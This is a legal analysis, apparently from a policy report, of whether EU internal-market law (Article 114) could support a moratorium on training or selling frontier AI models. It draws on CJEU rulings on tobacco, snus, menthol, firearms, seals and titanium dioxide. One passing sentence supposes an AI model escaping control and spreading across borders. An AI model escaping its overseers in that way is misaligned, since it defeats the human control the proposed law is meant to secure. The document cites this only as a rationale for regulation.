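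Few cinema advertisements or café parasols are shipped between member states, and the Court held that banning tobacco advertising on posters, on parasols and in cinemas "in no way" helped trade in the products concerned. It accepted that a law may include prohibitions that do not themselves help trade if they are necessary to stop people circumventing prohibitions that do, but thought it quite clear that these bans did not qualify.

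The directive failed even for the press because it had no free-movement clause. Article 5 let member states keep or adopt stricter rules, and nothing obliged them to admit a magazine that complied with the directive. Even if the Luxembourg magazine had dropped its tobacco advertisements, Belgium could still have kept it out under stricter rules. The Court could compare the directive with earlier ones on tar yields and cigarette labels, which had included such a clause.

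### What would a moratorium set free?

A training-only ban is hard to justify on this reasoning. Suppose Denmark forbids training above 10²⁵ FLOP and France allows it. Models still cross the border as before, but a data centre near Copenhagen cannot accept such a training run from Aubrac, the hypothetical developer near Lyon, and Aubrac cannot build its own site there for the run. Like the ban on posters, an EU-wide training ban would not remove the obstacle, because Aubrac would still be unable to train in Denmark and could no longer train in France either.

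The legislature could improve its position by adding a clause forbidding member states from restricting training at or below the threshold. Data centres could then sell computing capacity for those runs throughout the EU without meeting a different limit in each country. This would benefit the internal market, but only if some states were otherwise likely to set lower limits. Supporters of the moratorium may dislike the clause, because Denmark, for example, could no longer choose a stricter limit.

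A sales ban fits the newspaper reasoning much better. If Denmark banned sales of models above the threshold and France allowed them, Redmesa, the hypothetical developer in Texas, could sell its new model in Paris but not in Copenhagen, which is an ordinary obstacle to trade. A common sales ban with a free-movement clause would settle which models companies could sell throughout the EU, including all those at or below the threshold. The comparison is imperfect because a magazine can still be sold without its tobacco advertisements, whereas the law would ban Redmesa's model itself. The Court's later judgments on product bans bear on that difference.

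The AI Act almost certainly prevents member states from banning models that comply with it, so the EU would struggle to justify its own sales ban by arguing that national bans are likely to obstruct trade. This is another reason to write the sales ban as an amendment to the Act, which would adjust conditions the EU has already harmonised.

A combined ban might rely on the exception for circumvention. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a method called distillation. Aubrac could train a model above the threshold, keep it off the market, and use it to produce a smaller model that falls below the threshold and can be sold. Prohibiting the large training run would stop that, but Redmesa could do the same in Texas, where the prohibition would not apply. The EU could deal with both companies by counting the large run towards the smaller model's total, so the Court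 would probably ask why the EU needed to forbid training at all.

The Court accepted in paragraph 117 that a narrower tobacco advertising ban would have been lawful, but it annulled the whole directive because saving part of such a general prohibition would have meant rewriting it. A combined ban on sales and training would therefore be safer if it put the two rules in separate articles, each able to operate without the other. The sales ban might then survive if the Court annulled the rest.

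### When a distortion of competition is appreciable

The legislature's second justification for the directive was that differing national rules distorted competition. The Court required the distortion to be appreciable. Almost any difference between national laws gives some company an advantage, so if the smallest distortion were enough, the legislature's powers would be "practically unlimited" (paragraph 107).

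Advertising agencies in lenient countries did have an advantage, because they could grow larger and earn more. The Court called the effect on competition remote and indirect, and contrasted it with the effect of differences in production costs, which had led the Community to harmonise pollution rules for the titanium dioxide industry. But it accepted that differing rules on sponsorship could distort competition appreciably. Some sports events had moved from countries that banned tobacco sponsorship to countries that allowed it, which considerably affected the businesses that depended on them. Such distortions would have justified a ban on certain kinds of sponsorship, but not an outright ban on advertising.

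The Court reasoned differently about tobacco companies themselves. The Commission had argued that in countries with strict advertising rules they could compete only on price. The Court replied that this restricted the forms of competition for all companies there equally, and that the directive would extend the same restriction to every member state. *The Court annuls the directive* (Court of Justice of the European Communities, 2000) summarised the point by saying that a wide-ranging prohibition amounted to limiting the means available to companies "to enter or remain in the market" throughout the Community.

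### Would differing training limits distort competition between developers?

This is the best argument for a training-only ban, and it depends on how a national limit would work. Suppose the Danish limit applied only to data centres in Denmark. A Danish developer could rent chips in France and continue training there. This report's example run needs 10,000 chips for 35 days, or 8.4 million chip-hours, which costs €16.8 million at an assumed price of €2 an hour. If renting abroad cost 10% more, the developer would pay about €1.7 million extra, and it might pay nothing extra if it already rented abroad. A court could reasonably doubt that this was an appreciable distortion of competition.

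Danish data-centre operators would suffer much more than developers, because their customers would leave. They would be much like the businesses around a sports event that moved abroad. So a limit on sites might appreciably distort competition between data centres while barely affecting developers.

A limit on companies would be more serious. If Denmark forbade developers established there to train above the threshold anywhere in the world, a Danish company could not make a frontier model, while its French competitor could. That would distort competition at least as directly as a difference in production costs. The Danish company could move its headquarters, but the Court treated relocation as evidence of a distortion rather than a remedy.

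Even then, the remedy is a difficulty, because a common training-only ban would put the French company in the same position as the Danish one. The Court seemed willing to accept this for sponsorship, where a ban everywhere would have ended the movement of events, but not for tobacco sellers, where it would only have extended a restriction to every member state. The judgment does not explain how to tell the two situations apart. Perhaps the difference is that sponsorship rules gave businesses in one country an advantage over those in another, whereas the limits on tobacco sellers applied to everyone selling in the same country. On that reading, a training ban belongs with sponsorship, which would help its defenders considerably.

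They would still have to explain the advantage that the ban itself would give Redmesa. Germany had argued that the tobacco directive created new distortions of competition, particularly for makers of other goods that carried cigarette brands. The Court annulled the directive without deciding that point, so a future claimant could raise it again, though not against a sales ban.

### The narrower directive that survived

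The European Parliament and Council tried again with *Directive 2003/33/EC* (2003), which prohibited tobacco advertising in the press, on the radio and in online services. It also prohibited tobacco companies from sponsoring radio programmes, and banned tobacco sponsorship of events that involved several member states or had other cross-border effects. It left indirect advertising and the sponsorship of purely local events to national law. Article 8 forbade member states to restrict products or services that complied with the directive.

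The legislature also made the recitals more specific. It claimed that press advertising had already met certain obstacles, and that competition had already been distorted around some major sporting and cultural events. In 1998 it had mostly described what differences between national laws were likely to cause.

Germany challenged the directive's articles on the press, online services and radio, and lost in December 2006. In *The Court dismisses the action brought by Germany* (2006), the Court of Justice of the European Communities explained that when the legislature adopted the directive, national rules differed in ways that could impede trade. The Court read "printed publications" to mean newspapers, periodicals and magazines, but not posters, telephone directories or the bulletins of local associations. It again accepted that health could influence the legislature's choices.

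Germany had objected that many local newspapers never leave the country. The Court answered that exempting them would have made the scope of the ban uncertain. Advocate General Philippe Léger had argued the same in a passage quoted by IE-Forum. Weatherill reads the judgment to mean that a law need not have an actual link with cross-border trade in every situation it covers. This could help a moratorium, since a sales ban would not fail merely because it also covered a French model that its developer sold only in France. But the law as a whole must still serve the internal market, and the ruling on local newspapers would not save a law made up entirely of bans like the one on posters, which did nothing to help trade.

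### Vodafone and the proof that national laws will diverge

In 2010, the Court of Justice gave its most generous answer on how likely future divergence must be, in a case brought by Vodafone and other mobile operators (C-58/08). They challenged a regulation that capped both the retail price customers paid for calls made while travelling in another member state and the wholesale price operators charged one another for those calls.

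The operators argued that there was nothing to harmonise because, as Solicitors Journal's *Keep on roaming* puts it, the problem with national rules was that they were "harmoniously, weak", not that they differed. An opponent of a training moratorium would make a very similar argument if no member state limited training.

The Court of Justice still upheld the regulation. In its press release, it pointed to pressure on member states to address high charges. The states were likely to respond with differing national measures that lowered retail prices but left wholesale prices unchanged. If a foreign network charged 40 cents a minute to carry a call and a national law capped the customer's price at 35, the customer's own operator would lose 5 cents a minute. Such national measures could have significantly distorted competition and disrupted a Community-wide market.

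So the EU can act on pressure for national laws before any member state has passed one. Weatherill reports that the Court's Advocate General, Miguel Poiares Maduro, did not think the conditions for preventive harmonisation were met, which suggests how far the Court was prepared to go. However, the pressure in *Vodafone* pointed towards a particular kind of national law, and the Court could explain how that law would disrupt trade. General public anxiety about AI would not justify EU action in the same way, because it might lead to better testing, liability rules, more money for safety research or nothing.

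### What would count as evidence on AI training

The calls for a stop described earlier fall well short of this. WeMove Europe's petition asks the EU to act, so it is evidence of demand for an EU law, not of diverging national laws. The British parliamentarians who wanted a law against superintelligence are from outside the EU.

The evidence that matters would come from the member states. A training limit already in force in one of them would be the most useful, since it would give the EU a difference between national laws to harmonise. A government bill with a threshold and a realistic chance of passing would be nearly as good. A bill from a few opposition members would count for much less, unless similar bills appeared in other member states. Notifications to the Commission under the 2015 directive on technical rules would be especially convincing, because a state would have made them for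 its own purposes and not to help the EU win a case.

Governments can also supply evidence by stating their intentions. When the EU limited the carbon monoxide that cigarettes give off, it claimed in a recital that several member states would adopt their own limits if it did not act. The Court accepted the claim. If Denmark and Ireland announced that, without EU action, they would restrict frontier training at different thresholds, a similar recital would become credible.

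Without such evidence, the claim would be a forecast with no trend to support it. In 2000 the Court could point to national advertising laws that had been growing stricter for years. The planned gigafactories give at least some governments a reason not to restrict AI training, since each site will bring investment to its host country. A state competing for a gigafactory is therefore unlikely to prohibit the training it would host.

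Even with good evidence that national training bans are coming, the EU would meet only half of the test in paragraph 86, because it would still have to show that its own ban was designed to prevent the resulting harm to the market. If the EU banned only training, it would have to argue mainly that the national bans would distort competition. If it banned sales, the evidence should be about national limits on sales. A Danish bill to stop large training runs would then help only indirectly, for instance if the government also planned to keep out models that such runs produced elsewhere.

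### Is the case law only a drafting guide?

Weatherill doubts that any of these conditions restrains the legislature much. He argues that the Court's case law has become a "drafting guide". The Court says that obstacles must be likely and distortions appreciable, and the legislature writes those words into its recitals. The Court then has no plausible ground for annulling the law, because a prediction about what 27 parliaments might do is hard to disprove.

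The cases give him a good deal of support. In 2002 the Court upheld the cigarette rules, relying largely on their recitals and on submissions from the governments and institutions, most of which wanted the law to survive. In a 2005 case on food supplements, the Court mentioned a substantial number of complaints from businesses, but Weatherill found no sign that it had looked at any of them. In the second tobacco judgment, the Court again relied on the recitals. It went through them one medium at a time and concluded that they "clearly disclose" a market aim, in a passage reproduced in Tobacco Control Laws' *Federal Republic of Germany v. European Parliament* (2006).

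The 2000 annulment is harder to explain by drafting alone, because the 1998 directive already stated a market aim. Its first recital claimed that differences between national laws were likely to create barriers to trade and distort competition, and the Commission had redrafted the text more than once to emphasise that aim. The Court compared the recitals with the articles, found that most of the prohibitions did nothing to help trade, and annulled the directive.

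Weatherill could answer that the legislature did not yet have the guide in 1998 and has nearly always won since. This is true, but to get the second directive through, the legislature had to drop the bans on advertising on posters, on parasols and in cinemas, along with the right of member states to block complying products. By Weatherill's own account, the measures that went further ended up in a non-binding recommendation. His criticism therefore seems right about predictions that national laws will diverge, which the Court barely tests, but too strong about the content of a law, which the Court did test in 2000.

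He also discusses a rare later annulment, from 2006, in which the Court struck down a decision approving an agreement to give American authorities air passengers' data, because the transfer concerned public security and the state's activities in criminal law. Three years later the Court upheld a directive that required telecoms companies to retain data for use against serious crime, because it regulated the companies and not the police. A moratorium would also regulate companies, so it is closer to the second case, even if its recitals dealt mainly with hacking and loss of control.

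If a few governments were willing to announce national limits, drafters could probably show in a moratorium's recitals that obstacles to trade were likely. They could also give a sales ban a free-movement clause and define a class of models for it to protect. A training-only ban would be harder to support. Its drafters could point only to smaller training runs, which might move more freely between data centres, and to a competition argument that the Court accepted for sponsorship but rejected for tobacco.

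## Snus, menthol cigarettes and firearms: product bans the Court upheld

The Court has upheld EU laws that took oral tobacco, flavoured cigarettes and certain semi-automatic guns off the market. A sales ban on frontier models would also remove the product itself, whereas newspapers could still circulate without tobacco advertisements.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) has a standard sentence listing what measures under Article 114 may do, which it used in 2004 and repeated in *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2016), on menthol cigarettes. Such measures may require every member state to admit a product, may attach conditions, or may consist in "provisionally or definitively prohibiting the marketing of a product or products". A temporary ban on selling frontier models would provisionally prohibit their marketing, so its form alone would not be a reason to annul it. The list does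 not mention bans on making a product.

A ban on one product can improve the market for another. Suppose a manufacturer makes a plain cigarette with a little liquorice, which softens the smoke but which nobody can taste. One member state forbids menthol, another forbids menthol and liquorice, and a third has no rule, so the manufacturer can sell the cigarette in only two of the three. The EU then prohibits cigarettes with a noticeable flavour and forbids member states to keep out those without one. Menthol cigarettes disappear from the third state, the only one that still allowed them, and the plain cigarette can now be sold in all three.

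This justification for a ban works only if a product that stays on the market benefits from it, and if national rules would otherwise have obstructed trade in that product. The cases differ considerably in how well they meet these conditions.

### Snus

Snus is moist tobacco that users hold under the lip. Swedes have used it for generations, but it was new to most of the European Community when companies began selling it more widely in the 1980s. A few member states banned it or prepared to, largely because it appealed to young people, and in 1992 the Community prohibited it everywhere. Sweden obtained an exemption when it joined in 1995. The producer Swedish Match and the German distributor Arnold André challenged the ban after a 2001 directive repeated it, but the Court ruled against them in December 2004, in *Swedish Match* (C-210/03) and *Arnold André* (C-434/02).

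The difference between national laws was easy to show, since a shop could sell the same tin of snus in one country but not in another. The Court treated the national bans as obstacles to trade, which Article 114 allowed the legislature to remove. But the legislature removed them by extending the ban to the countries that did not have one, which did not allow anyone to sell more snus.

Advocate General Leendert Geelhoed admitted that the ban could not improve trading conditions for snus itself. He argued that it helped related products, as authorities would need less effort to control other smokeless tobacco if snus was off the market. Delhomme (2018), in *Between Market Integration and Public Health*, finds this argument hard to defend, because easier enforcement removes no barrier that a manufacturer of those other products faces. He seems right, since the same argument would let the EU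 ban almost any product that inspectors find troublesome.

Geelhoed also argued that the aim is a single market that differing national rules do not fragment, and that such a market need not admit every product, particularly one that harms its users. Derrick Wyatt, an EU law scholar whom Delhomme quotes, replied that banning such a product contributes nothing to trade and merely asserts that a central authority decides what people may sell.

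The snus ban left chewing tobacco, a similar product, on sale. In the snus cases, the Court accepted that a product's novelty may justify special or stricter rules. Defenders of a moratorium could rely on that reasoning if the law stopped new frontier models but left older ones on the market.

### Menthol cigarettes and Poland's objections

In 2014 the EU prohibited cigarettes and rolling tobacco with a "characterising flavour", meaning a clearly noticeable smell or taste other than tobacco. The ban was to apply from May 2016, but products with at least 3% of EU-wide sales in their category, including menthol, had until May 2020. Poland, where many people made and smoked menthol cigarettes, asked the Court to annul the relevant provisions, with Romania's support. Poland argued that the member states had no differing rules on menthol and were unlikely to adopt any. According to the summary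 of its application in EU Law Radar's *Case C-547/14, Philip Morris Brands*, it also argued that the ban created obstacles "which did not exist before the directive was adopted".

The Court dismissed the action on 4 May 2016. It held that the legislature did not have to show that national rules differed on menthol in particular. Like other flavours, menthol masks the harshness of smoke and makes it easier to start smoking, so the legislature could treat all flavoured tobacco as one class. It was enough that national rules differed for the class as a whole. Some member states had lists of permitted or forbidden flavourings, which varied from state to state, and others had no rules at all.

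In her Opinion of 23 December 2015, Advocate General Kokott called Poland's approach "salami slicing". In her view, Article 114 had to support the directive as a whole, and the legislature did not have to justify each market segment or ingredient separately. She added that Poland was also wrong on the facts, because Belgium and Germany had already banned certain menthol capsules in cigarettes. The number of states with such rules mattered little to her because the conditions for using Article 114 are "not quantitative, but qualitative", so any existing or specifically anticipated disruption of trade may be enough. This suggests that a single serious national law restricting frontier models could strongly support using Article 114 for a moratorium.

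In court, Poland's complaint about new obstacles was mainly that the ban was vague. Without a list of forbidden flavours, Poland said, one state might consider a faintly minty cigarette flavoured while its neighbour did not. The Court pointed to three mechanisms in the directive. The Commission could decide whether a particular product fell under the ban, it had to adopt common rules for making such decisions, and once at least three states had prohibited products because of a certain additive, it could set a maximum level for that additive across the EU. The Court preferred these mechanisms to a list, which manufacturers would soon make obsolete or evade.

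A moratorium would need something similar, since a list of forbidden models would be out of date within months, and two authorities could disagree about how much computation went into one model. But the judgment does not settle how much of this the legislature may delegate. In *Philip Morris* (C-547/14), a parallel case decided the same day, the Court refused to examine the challenges to the Commission's powers because they had no bearing on the dispute in the British court.

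In *Philip Morris*, whose text EU Law Radar reproduces, the Court also said that the flavour ban was meant in particular to secure the free movement of tobacco products in general. The directive contained a clause providing for the free movement of products that met its requirements. Kokott called the ban on flavoured products "the price for the free circulation" of normal ones.

That freedom had a limit, because the directive let a member state prohibit an entire category of tobacco products if its own specific situation and the protection of public health required it. The Court accepted this because the directive was not meant to decide whether tobacco as such should be lawful. But it held that states could not add their own packaging requirements on matters the directive had harmonised. A moratorium could follow the same approach. Denmark could not use the threshold as a reason to exclude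 a model that complied with the EU's, but the law could leave it free to ban a whole category of AI, such as models that operate weapons. Letting Denmark choose a lower threshold would undo the harmonisation.

### Is the reasoning circular?

Delhomme (2017), in *Internal Market as an Excuse*, accuses the Court of circular reasoning. When asked how banning a product removes obstacles to trade, the Court answered that a ban eliminates differences between national laws, which serves the internal market. But the obstacle in this case was itself a ban, so replacing several national bans with an EU-wide one makes the law uniform by extending the obstacle to every member state.

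Delhomme distinguishes "constructive" bans, which help other goods of the same class to circulate, from "destructive" ones, which only end trade in the product they cover. A law that excludes unsafe toasters so that safe ones can move freely is constructive, and he accepts that such a law creates a market. He classes the bans on snus and flavoured cigarettes as destructive.

Kokott treated flavoured and plain cigarettes as versions of one product, and the ban as merely a restriction on what that product may contain. Delhomme argues that if the two were interchangeable, smokers who could no longer buy menthols would switch to plain cigarettes, and the ban would not reduce smoking. But the legislature adopted the ban because it expected less smoking, so it must have thought they were different products. He also points out that neither the Court nor Kokott had economic evidence that the ban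 would increase trade in any product.

The best reply is that free movement depends on whether a manufacturer can sell one version of its product throughout the EU, not on whether customers of a banned version would buy the permitted one. If national rules on additives differ, a cigarette maker has to check or change its recipe for each country, even if no menthol smoker would buy its plain cigarettes. The article of the directive that contained the flavour ban also forbade member states to prohibit additives essential to making tobacco products, such as sugar to replace what the leaf loses in curing, unless the additives gave the product a noticeable flavour or made it appreciably more harmful or addictive. This helped makers of ordinary cigarettes, although nobody measured the benefit.

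The reply does not justify the snus ban, because no version of snus complies. The defence of that ban has to rest on the treaty's structure. If some states ban a product for health reasons and others allow it, the EU can remove the difference by making the product legal everywhere or illegal everywhere. If Article 114 permitted only the first, harmonisation would always mean deregulation, and the requirement in Article 114(3) to aim at a high level of protection would have little effect whenever a national ban was the more protective rule. Delhomme himself warns against a reading that would confine the legislature to deregulating national markets.

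This argument defends the EU's choice between two ways of making the law uniform. It depends on national laws differing already or soon, so it has little force if no member state has banned the product. The snus ban met this condition because several member states had acted before the Community did. If the EU banned sales of frontier models, there would be no such national laws to cite, so the ban's defenders would have to point to something else that made them likely.

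### What the tobacco convention proved

For flavoured cigarettes, part of the proof came from outside the EU. The EU and its member states are parties to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, and the parties later adopted guidelines by consensus. These recommend that countries regulate, "by prohibiting or restricting", ingredients that make tobacco more pleasant to use. The guidelines mention menthol, although the convention does not.

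The guidelines are not binding, but the Court gave them considerable weight because they rested on the best available scientific evidence and the EU and its member states had agreed to them. They recommended that every state act but let each choose how. One state might ban menthol, another might limit its quantity, and a third might allow menthol but ban vanilla. The Court therefore found it foreseeable, "with a sufficient degree of probability", that national rules would have developed differently without an EU law.

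Poland could fairly ask why so few states had adopted rules on menthol if the guidelines encouraged them to legislate. Kokott answered that the Commission had begun preparing its own law at about the time the guidelines appeared, so national governments had reason to wait. Ireland and France confirmed in court that they would otherwise have been expected to legislate. This argument is generous to the EU legislature because it lets the legislature use its own plans to explain the absence of national laws. But it is more specific than a bare prediction, since the states had made an international commitment on the subject, the guidelines named menthol, and two governments described their own practice.

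Nothing comparable exists for frontier training. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on artificial intelligence, which the EU has signed, requires parties to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI. The convention concerns the use of AI rather than its training, and it sets no limit on computation. A court would probably regard it as weak evidence that Denmark and France were about to adopt different thresholds.

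A future agreement could be much better evidence, especially if it were loose. If governments agreed to "prohibit or restrict" sales of models above a level that each would set for itself, the menthol reasoning would apply almost unchanged. A single agreed threshold and date would leave national laws less room to differ, so defenders of an EU law would need to rely more on differences in timing and enforcement. The subject of the agreement also matters, because the tobacco guidelines concerned what cigarettes contain, and national laws following them would have obstructed cigarette sales. An agreement only about training would make national training bans likely, but those would not obstruct sales of models.

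### Poland's subsidiarity plea

Poland also relied on subsidiarity. Under Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU may act in areas where it shares power with the member states, including the internal market, only if the member states cannot sufficiently achieve the law's objectives themselves and the EU can achieve them better. Subsidiarity determines whether, in a given case, the EU should use a power that Article 114 gives it.

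Poland argued that menthol cigarettes sold well mainly in Poland, Slovakia and Finland, so any health problem was local and those countries could deal with it. The Court replied that the directive had two interdependent objectives, a smoothly functioning tobacco market and a high level of health protection. Even if individual states could protect health better, separate action would leave flavoured cigarettes legal in some countries and illegal in others, which would defeat the market objective. The Court also doubted that sales were so concentrated, since Poland's own figures showed at least eight other member states where menthol's market share exceeded its share across the EU.

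Poland had a stronger argument about the reasons the legislature gave. The recital on subsidiarity mostly repeated the treaty. Kokott called it "an empty formula" and advised the legislature to stop using such wording, but neither she nor the Court thought the flaw serious enough to annul the law. Other recitals and the Commission's impact assessment (its study of a proposal's likely effects) explained why national action would fall short. The Court added that Poland had taken part in the negotiations and could hardly claim not to know the reasons.

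The subsidiarity review was light. Kokott thought courts should ask only whether the institutions had an adequate factual basis and avoided a manifest error, and she left most of the scrutiny to national parliaments. If enough parliaments object to a proposal on subsidiarity grounds, the Commission must reconsider it. Too few objected to the tobacco directive to require this. But Kokott rejected the institutions' claim that any law meeting the conditions of Article 114 automatically satisfies subsidiarity, and she suggested a stricter review where a law touches a state's national identity.

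A government challenging a moratorium might argue, much as Poland did, that only a few countries have the data centres and developers that the law would affect. This argument would probably fail against a sales ban, because Redmesa, the hypothetical developer in Texas, sells to customers in all 27 member states. A training-only ban would be more vulnerable. The Court's answer to Poland depended on a market objective that separate national action would frustrate, and it is hard to identify one for a training-only ban. Its defenders could say that an escaped model could spread across borders, which is a good reason for common action on safety but not a market objective.

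### Firearms: adding bans to a law that already exists

In the cases so far, defenders of an EU ban needed national laws that differed or were likely to differ. The firearms case could help them avoid much of that difficulty. A 1991 directive set conditions for acquiring and holding various categories of civilian firearms, because the member states were abolishing checks at their internal borders (Wahl 2020, *CJEU Rules on Public Security Measure within EU Competence*). After the terrorist attacks in Paris and Copenhagen, the EU amended the directive in 2017 to prohibit certain semi-automatic weapons and magazines (Radio Prague International, *CJEU dismisses Czech Republic's case against EU firearms directive*). Only the Czech Republic, Poland and Luxembourg opposed the amendment in the Council (EU Law Analysis 2020).

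The Czech Republic challenged the 2017 amendment to the EU's firearms directive at the CJEU. According to Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston's opinion, it argued that the legislature had used Article 114 for a measure whose real objective was to prevent crime, particularly terrorism. The original 1991 directive had already dealt with differences in national gun laws, and in the Czech view the amendment removed no further obstacle and only made the rules stricter for the sake of security. A government outvoted on a moratorium would surely make the same kind of argument.

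The Court dismissed the action in December 2019, sitting as a Grand Chamber, the larger formation it uses for important cases. Its press release answers the Czech argument first. The legislature may adapt an Article 114 law to new circumstances or new knowledge to protect the general interests that the treaties recognise, even if the law has already removed every obstacle to trade in its field. Otherwise a safety rule adopted for the internal market could never become stricter once it had opened the market.

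In *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019), the Court held that the legal basis of an amending act may depend partly on the aim and content of the act it amends. This mattered because the 2017 amendment, read alone, looked like a security law. The Court pointed out that judging the amendment alone would lead to a paradox, because the legislature could not add the new prohibitions to the old directive but could repeal that directive and adopt a complete new one containing exactly the same prohibitions.

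Read together, the two directives let some civilian firearms move between member states subject to safety guarantees, which the amendment changed. The firearms case is closer to a moratorium than the tobacco cases are, because the danger was deliberate violence rather than a consumer's illness. It also shows that Article 114 can support rules on possession. Gun owners travel with their guns, so differing rules on who may hold one can obstruct movement even when no gun is sold.

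The Commission also proposed the firearms directive in haste, without an impact assessment. Agence Europe's *CJEU confirms validity of revised directive on firearms* reports that the Court did not regard this as a breach of proportionality. A moratorium following an accident would probably be just as hurried. The institutions would still need to show that they had enough information to justify their choice, but that information could come from other studies.

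The principle must have limits, or the EU could attach any prohibition to any market law. The 1991 firearms directive already regulated the kinds of weapon that the 2017 amendment banned, and it prohibited some others. An amendment that brought a different kind of activity into an existing law would be harder to present as an adaptation. The Court would presumably ask whether the added part served the market on its own.

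### Seal products: a ban with exceptions

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of almost all seal products because many Europeans objected to the way hunters killed the animals. Some member states had already banned seal products, and others were considering it. The EU made exceptions for products of traditional hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, for travellers' personal belongings, and for small non-profit sales from hunts to manage marine resources. Inuit organisations, hunters and companies challenged the Commission's detailed rules, and through them the ban itself. They lost in the General Court in 2013 (T-526/10) and on appeal in 2015 (C-398/13 P).

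The ban left little of the seal market, so the EU legislature could not justify it as much help to that market. In the preamble, it relied instead on the benefit to other goods. Buyers cannot easily tell whether a leather bag, a fur trim or an omega-3 capsule comes from a seal, and the legislature argued that a confusing set of national rules might put them off similar products that contain no seal. A ban may therefore help products other than those it forbids.

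This reasoning applies fairly well to AI. A hospital in Lyon that buys scheduling software may not know which model the software runs on. If some member states banned certain models and others did not, a supplier might have to prove in each country that its product contained no banned model, and cautious customers might avoid it anyway. A common ban with a common certificate would help that supplier, even if it had never built a model.

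The exemptions show that the EU can exempt a group for reasons unrelated to the danger if it can explain why that group's situation is different. The Court accepted an exemption for Switzerland in the firearms directive on similar grounds. Swiss conscripts may keep certain military weapons when they leave the army, and no member state was in a comparable position. A moratorium could therefore exempt, for example, models that public laboratories sell at cost for medical research. An exemption for European developers alone would need a much better explanation than industrial policy.

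### A sales ban in the AI Act

Suppose the EU amended the AI Act to ban placing on the market any general-purpose model trained after a certain date with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the amendment also barred member states from excluding models at or below that threshold because of their training compute. If the Court followed its reasoning in the firearms case, it would examine the ban together with the rest of the Act.

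The firearms case largely answers the objection that the EU has no obstacle left to remove because the Act already prevents national sales bans. The Court accepted that the obstacles had gone and still allowed stricter rules. Defenders of the amendment would need to show that circumstances or knowledge had changed since 2024, and could cite the July break-in at Hugging Face. The amendment would also stay within the Act's existing subject, since the Act already sets conditions for selling these models and gives the Commission power to have a model withdrawn.

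A training-only ban is different, because the Act now excludes research and development before a model reaches the market. An amendment that repealed that exclusion and prohibited the training would give the Act a new subject rather than adjust its conditions of sale. The training half of a combined ban would have the same problem.

The sales ban would leave a considerable market that the free-movement clause could help. Developers could still sell models at or below the threshold and frontier models trained before the date, and other companies could still sell the many products they build on both. The clause would give sellers a more explicit guarantee than they have now, since the Act contains no separate clause of that kind. Judging by the menthol case, the Court would not ask for figures on how much trade this would add.

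Some developers could even adapt their product, as a cigarette maker can leave out the menthol. Redmesa's model, at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is only a little over the threshold. If the company trained the same 50 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens instead of 40 trillion, the total would be

6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

just below the threshold. It would give up less than a fifth of its training data and could sell the result in every member state. Seen this way, the ban is a rule about how developers may make general-purpose models, and the class of products survives.

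But most of the companies a moratorium is meant to stop are far above the threshold. A developer planning a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have to reduce it a hundredfold, and the resulting model would not be a frontier model in any useful sense. If the law excludes every new frontier model, no version of that product can be sold, as with snus. Opponents would say that the EU had eliminated the market for new frontier models and justified it by pointing to the market for smaller models, which needed no help.

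Much would then depend on which class of products the Court had in mind. The menthol judgment favours the legislature, because it let the EU treat products with similar characteristics and effects as one group. Small and large models work in much the same way and often do the same jobs, so general-purpose models would be a reasonable class. But the case for a moratorium rests on the claim that models above the threshold are dangerous in a way that smaller ones are not. The more convincingly the preamble explains this special danger, the less the banned and permitted models look like versions of one product, which is Delhomme's objection to the menthol ban in another form. The Act already puts models with systemic risk in a separate category.

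The Court rejected that kind of objection for cigarettes and would probably reject it here. It upheld the snus ban without identifying any very convincing benefit to other products, and the firearms judgment would also support an amendment to the AI Act. But none of the cases involved a ban on an industry's leading products. The Commission expected the flavour ban to reduce cigarette consumption by 0.5 to 0.8% over five years, and menthol had a long transition period. A sales ban would deny European customers the newest and most valuable models from the day it applied. The Court would consider that effect mainly under proportionality, but the effect might also make the judges less willing to accept that the ban was good for the market.

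The legislature could reduce the risk by allowing a model above the threshold to be sold once it passed specified safety tests, although the measure would no longer be a moratorium after the first model passed. The ban would then resemble the exclusion of unsafe toasters, which even Delhomme and Wyatt accept, because a compliant frontier model could circulate throughout the EU.

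## Titanium dioxide, export cigarettes and animal testing: rules on making rather than selling

The judgments on snus, menthol and firearms concerned things that people buy or carry across borders. A developer trains a model before selling it, and may never sell it, so a training ban needs support from cases about production. The Court of Justice has ruled on internal market laws covering waste from titanium dioxide factories and the manufacture of cigarettes for export. EU cosmetics law bans animal testing itself, as well as the sale of products tested on animals.

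Even Germany, which challenged the tobacco advertising ban in *Germany v Parliament and Council* (2000), accepted that a market law may forbid harmful manufacturing processes. According to the summary of its case, it argued that such a prohibition creates an internal market because companies can then make and sell the product without risk to health. So Article 114 reaches production in some circumstances, and the dispute over a training ban would be about which circumstances qualify.

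### Titanium dioxide and the cost of production

Titanium dioxide is a white pigment used in paint. *Titanium dioxide* (2022), by the environmental policy institute IEEP, explains that making it can produce much more waste than pigment, and that factories often dumped this waste at sea or in estuaries. In 1972 "red mud" from an Italian plant set off strong protests in Corsica and led to a court case.

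A 1989 directive banned certain kinds of waste from existing titanium dioxide plants and set limits for others. The Council adopted it under the treaty's article on the environment, which then required unanimity and gave Parliament only a right to be consulted. The Commission had proposed using Article 100a, the predecessor of Article 114, which allowed majority voting and gave Parliament a larger role. The Commission took the Council to court over the choice, with Parliament's support.

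In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (1991), the Court found that the titanium dioxide directive pursued environmental protection and fair competition inseparably. A law with two such aims normally needs to be based on the treaty article for each. The Court had to choose one here because the two articles' procedures were incompatible. One required unanimity, which would have made the larger role that the other gave Parliament meaningless.

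The Court chose Article 100a, the market article, mainly because national waste rules affect the cost of making titanium dioxide. A factory in a strict country pays for waste treatment that its competitor in a lenient country avoids, and this may appreciably distort competition. The Court held that a law aligning national rules on "production conditions in a given industrial sector" to remove such distortions falls under Article 100a. It annulled the directive because the Council had used the wrong article.

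This reasoning applies quite well to rules on how developers train models. Suppose Denmark required training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP to take place in an isolated, guarded facility, which raised costs by 20%, while France required nothing. The report's example 35-day run costs €16.8 million at €2 per chip-hour, so the Danish rule would add about €3.4 million. A common EU standard would remove the difference, and the legislature could choose the stricter one.

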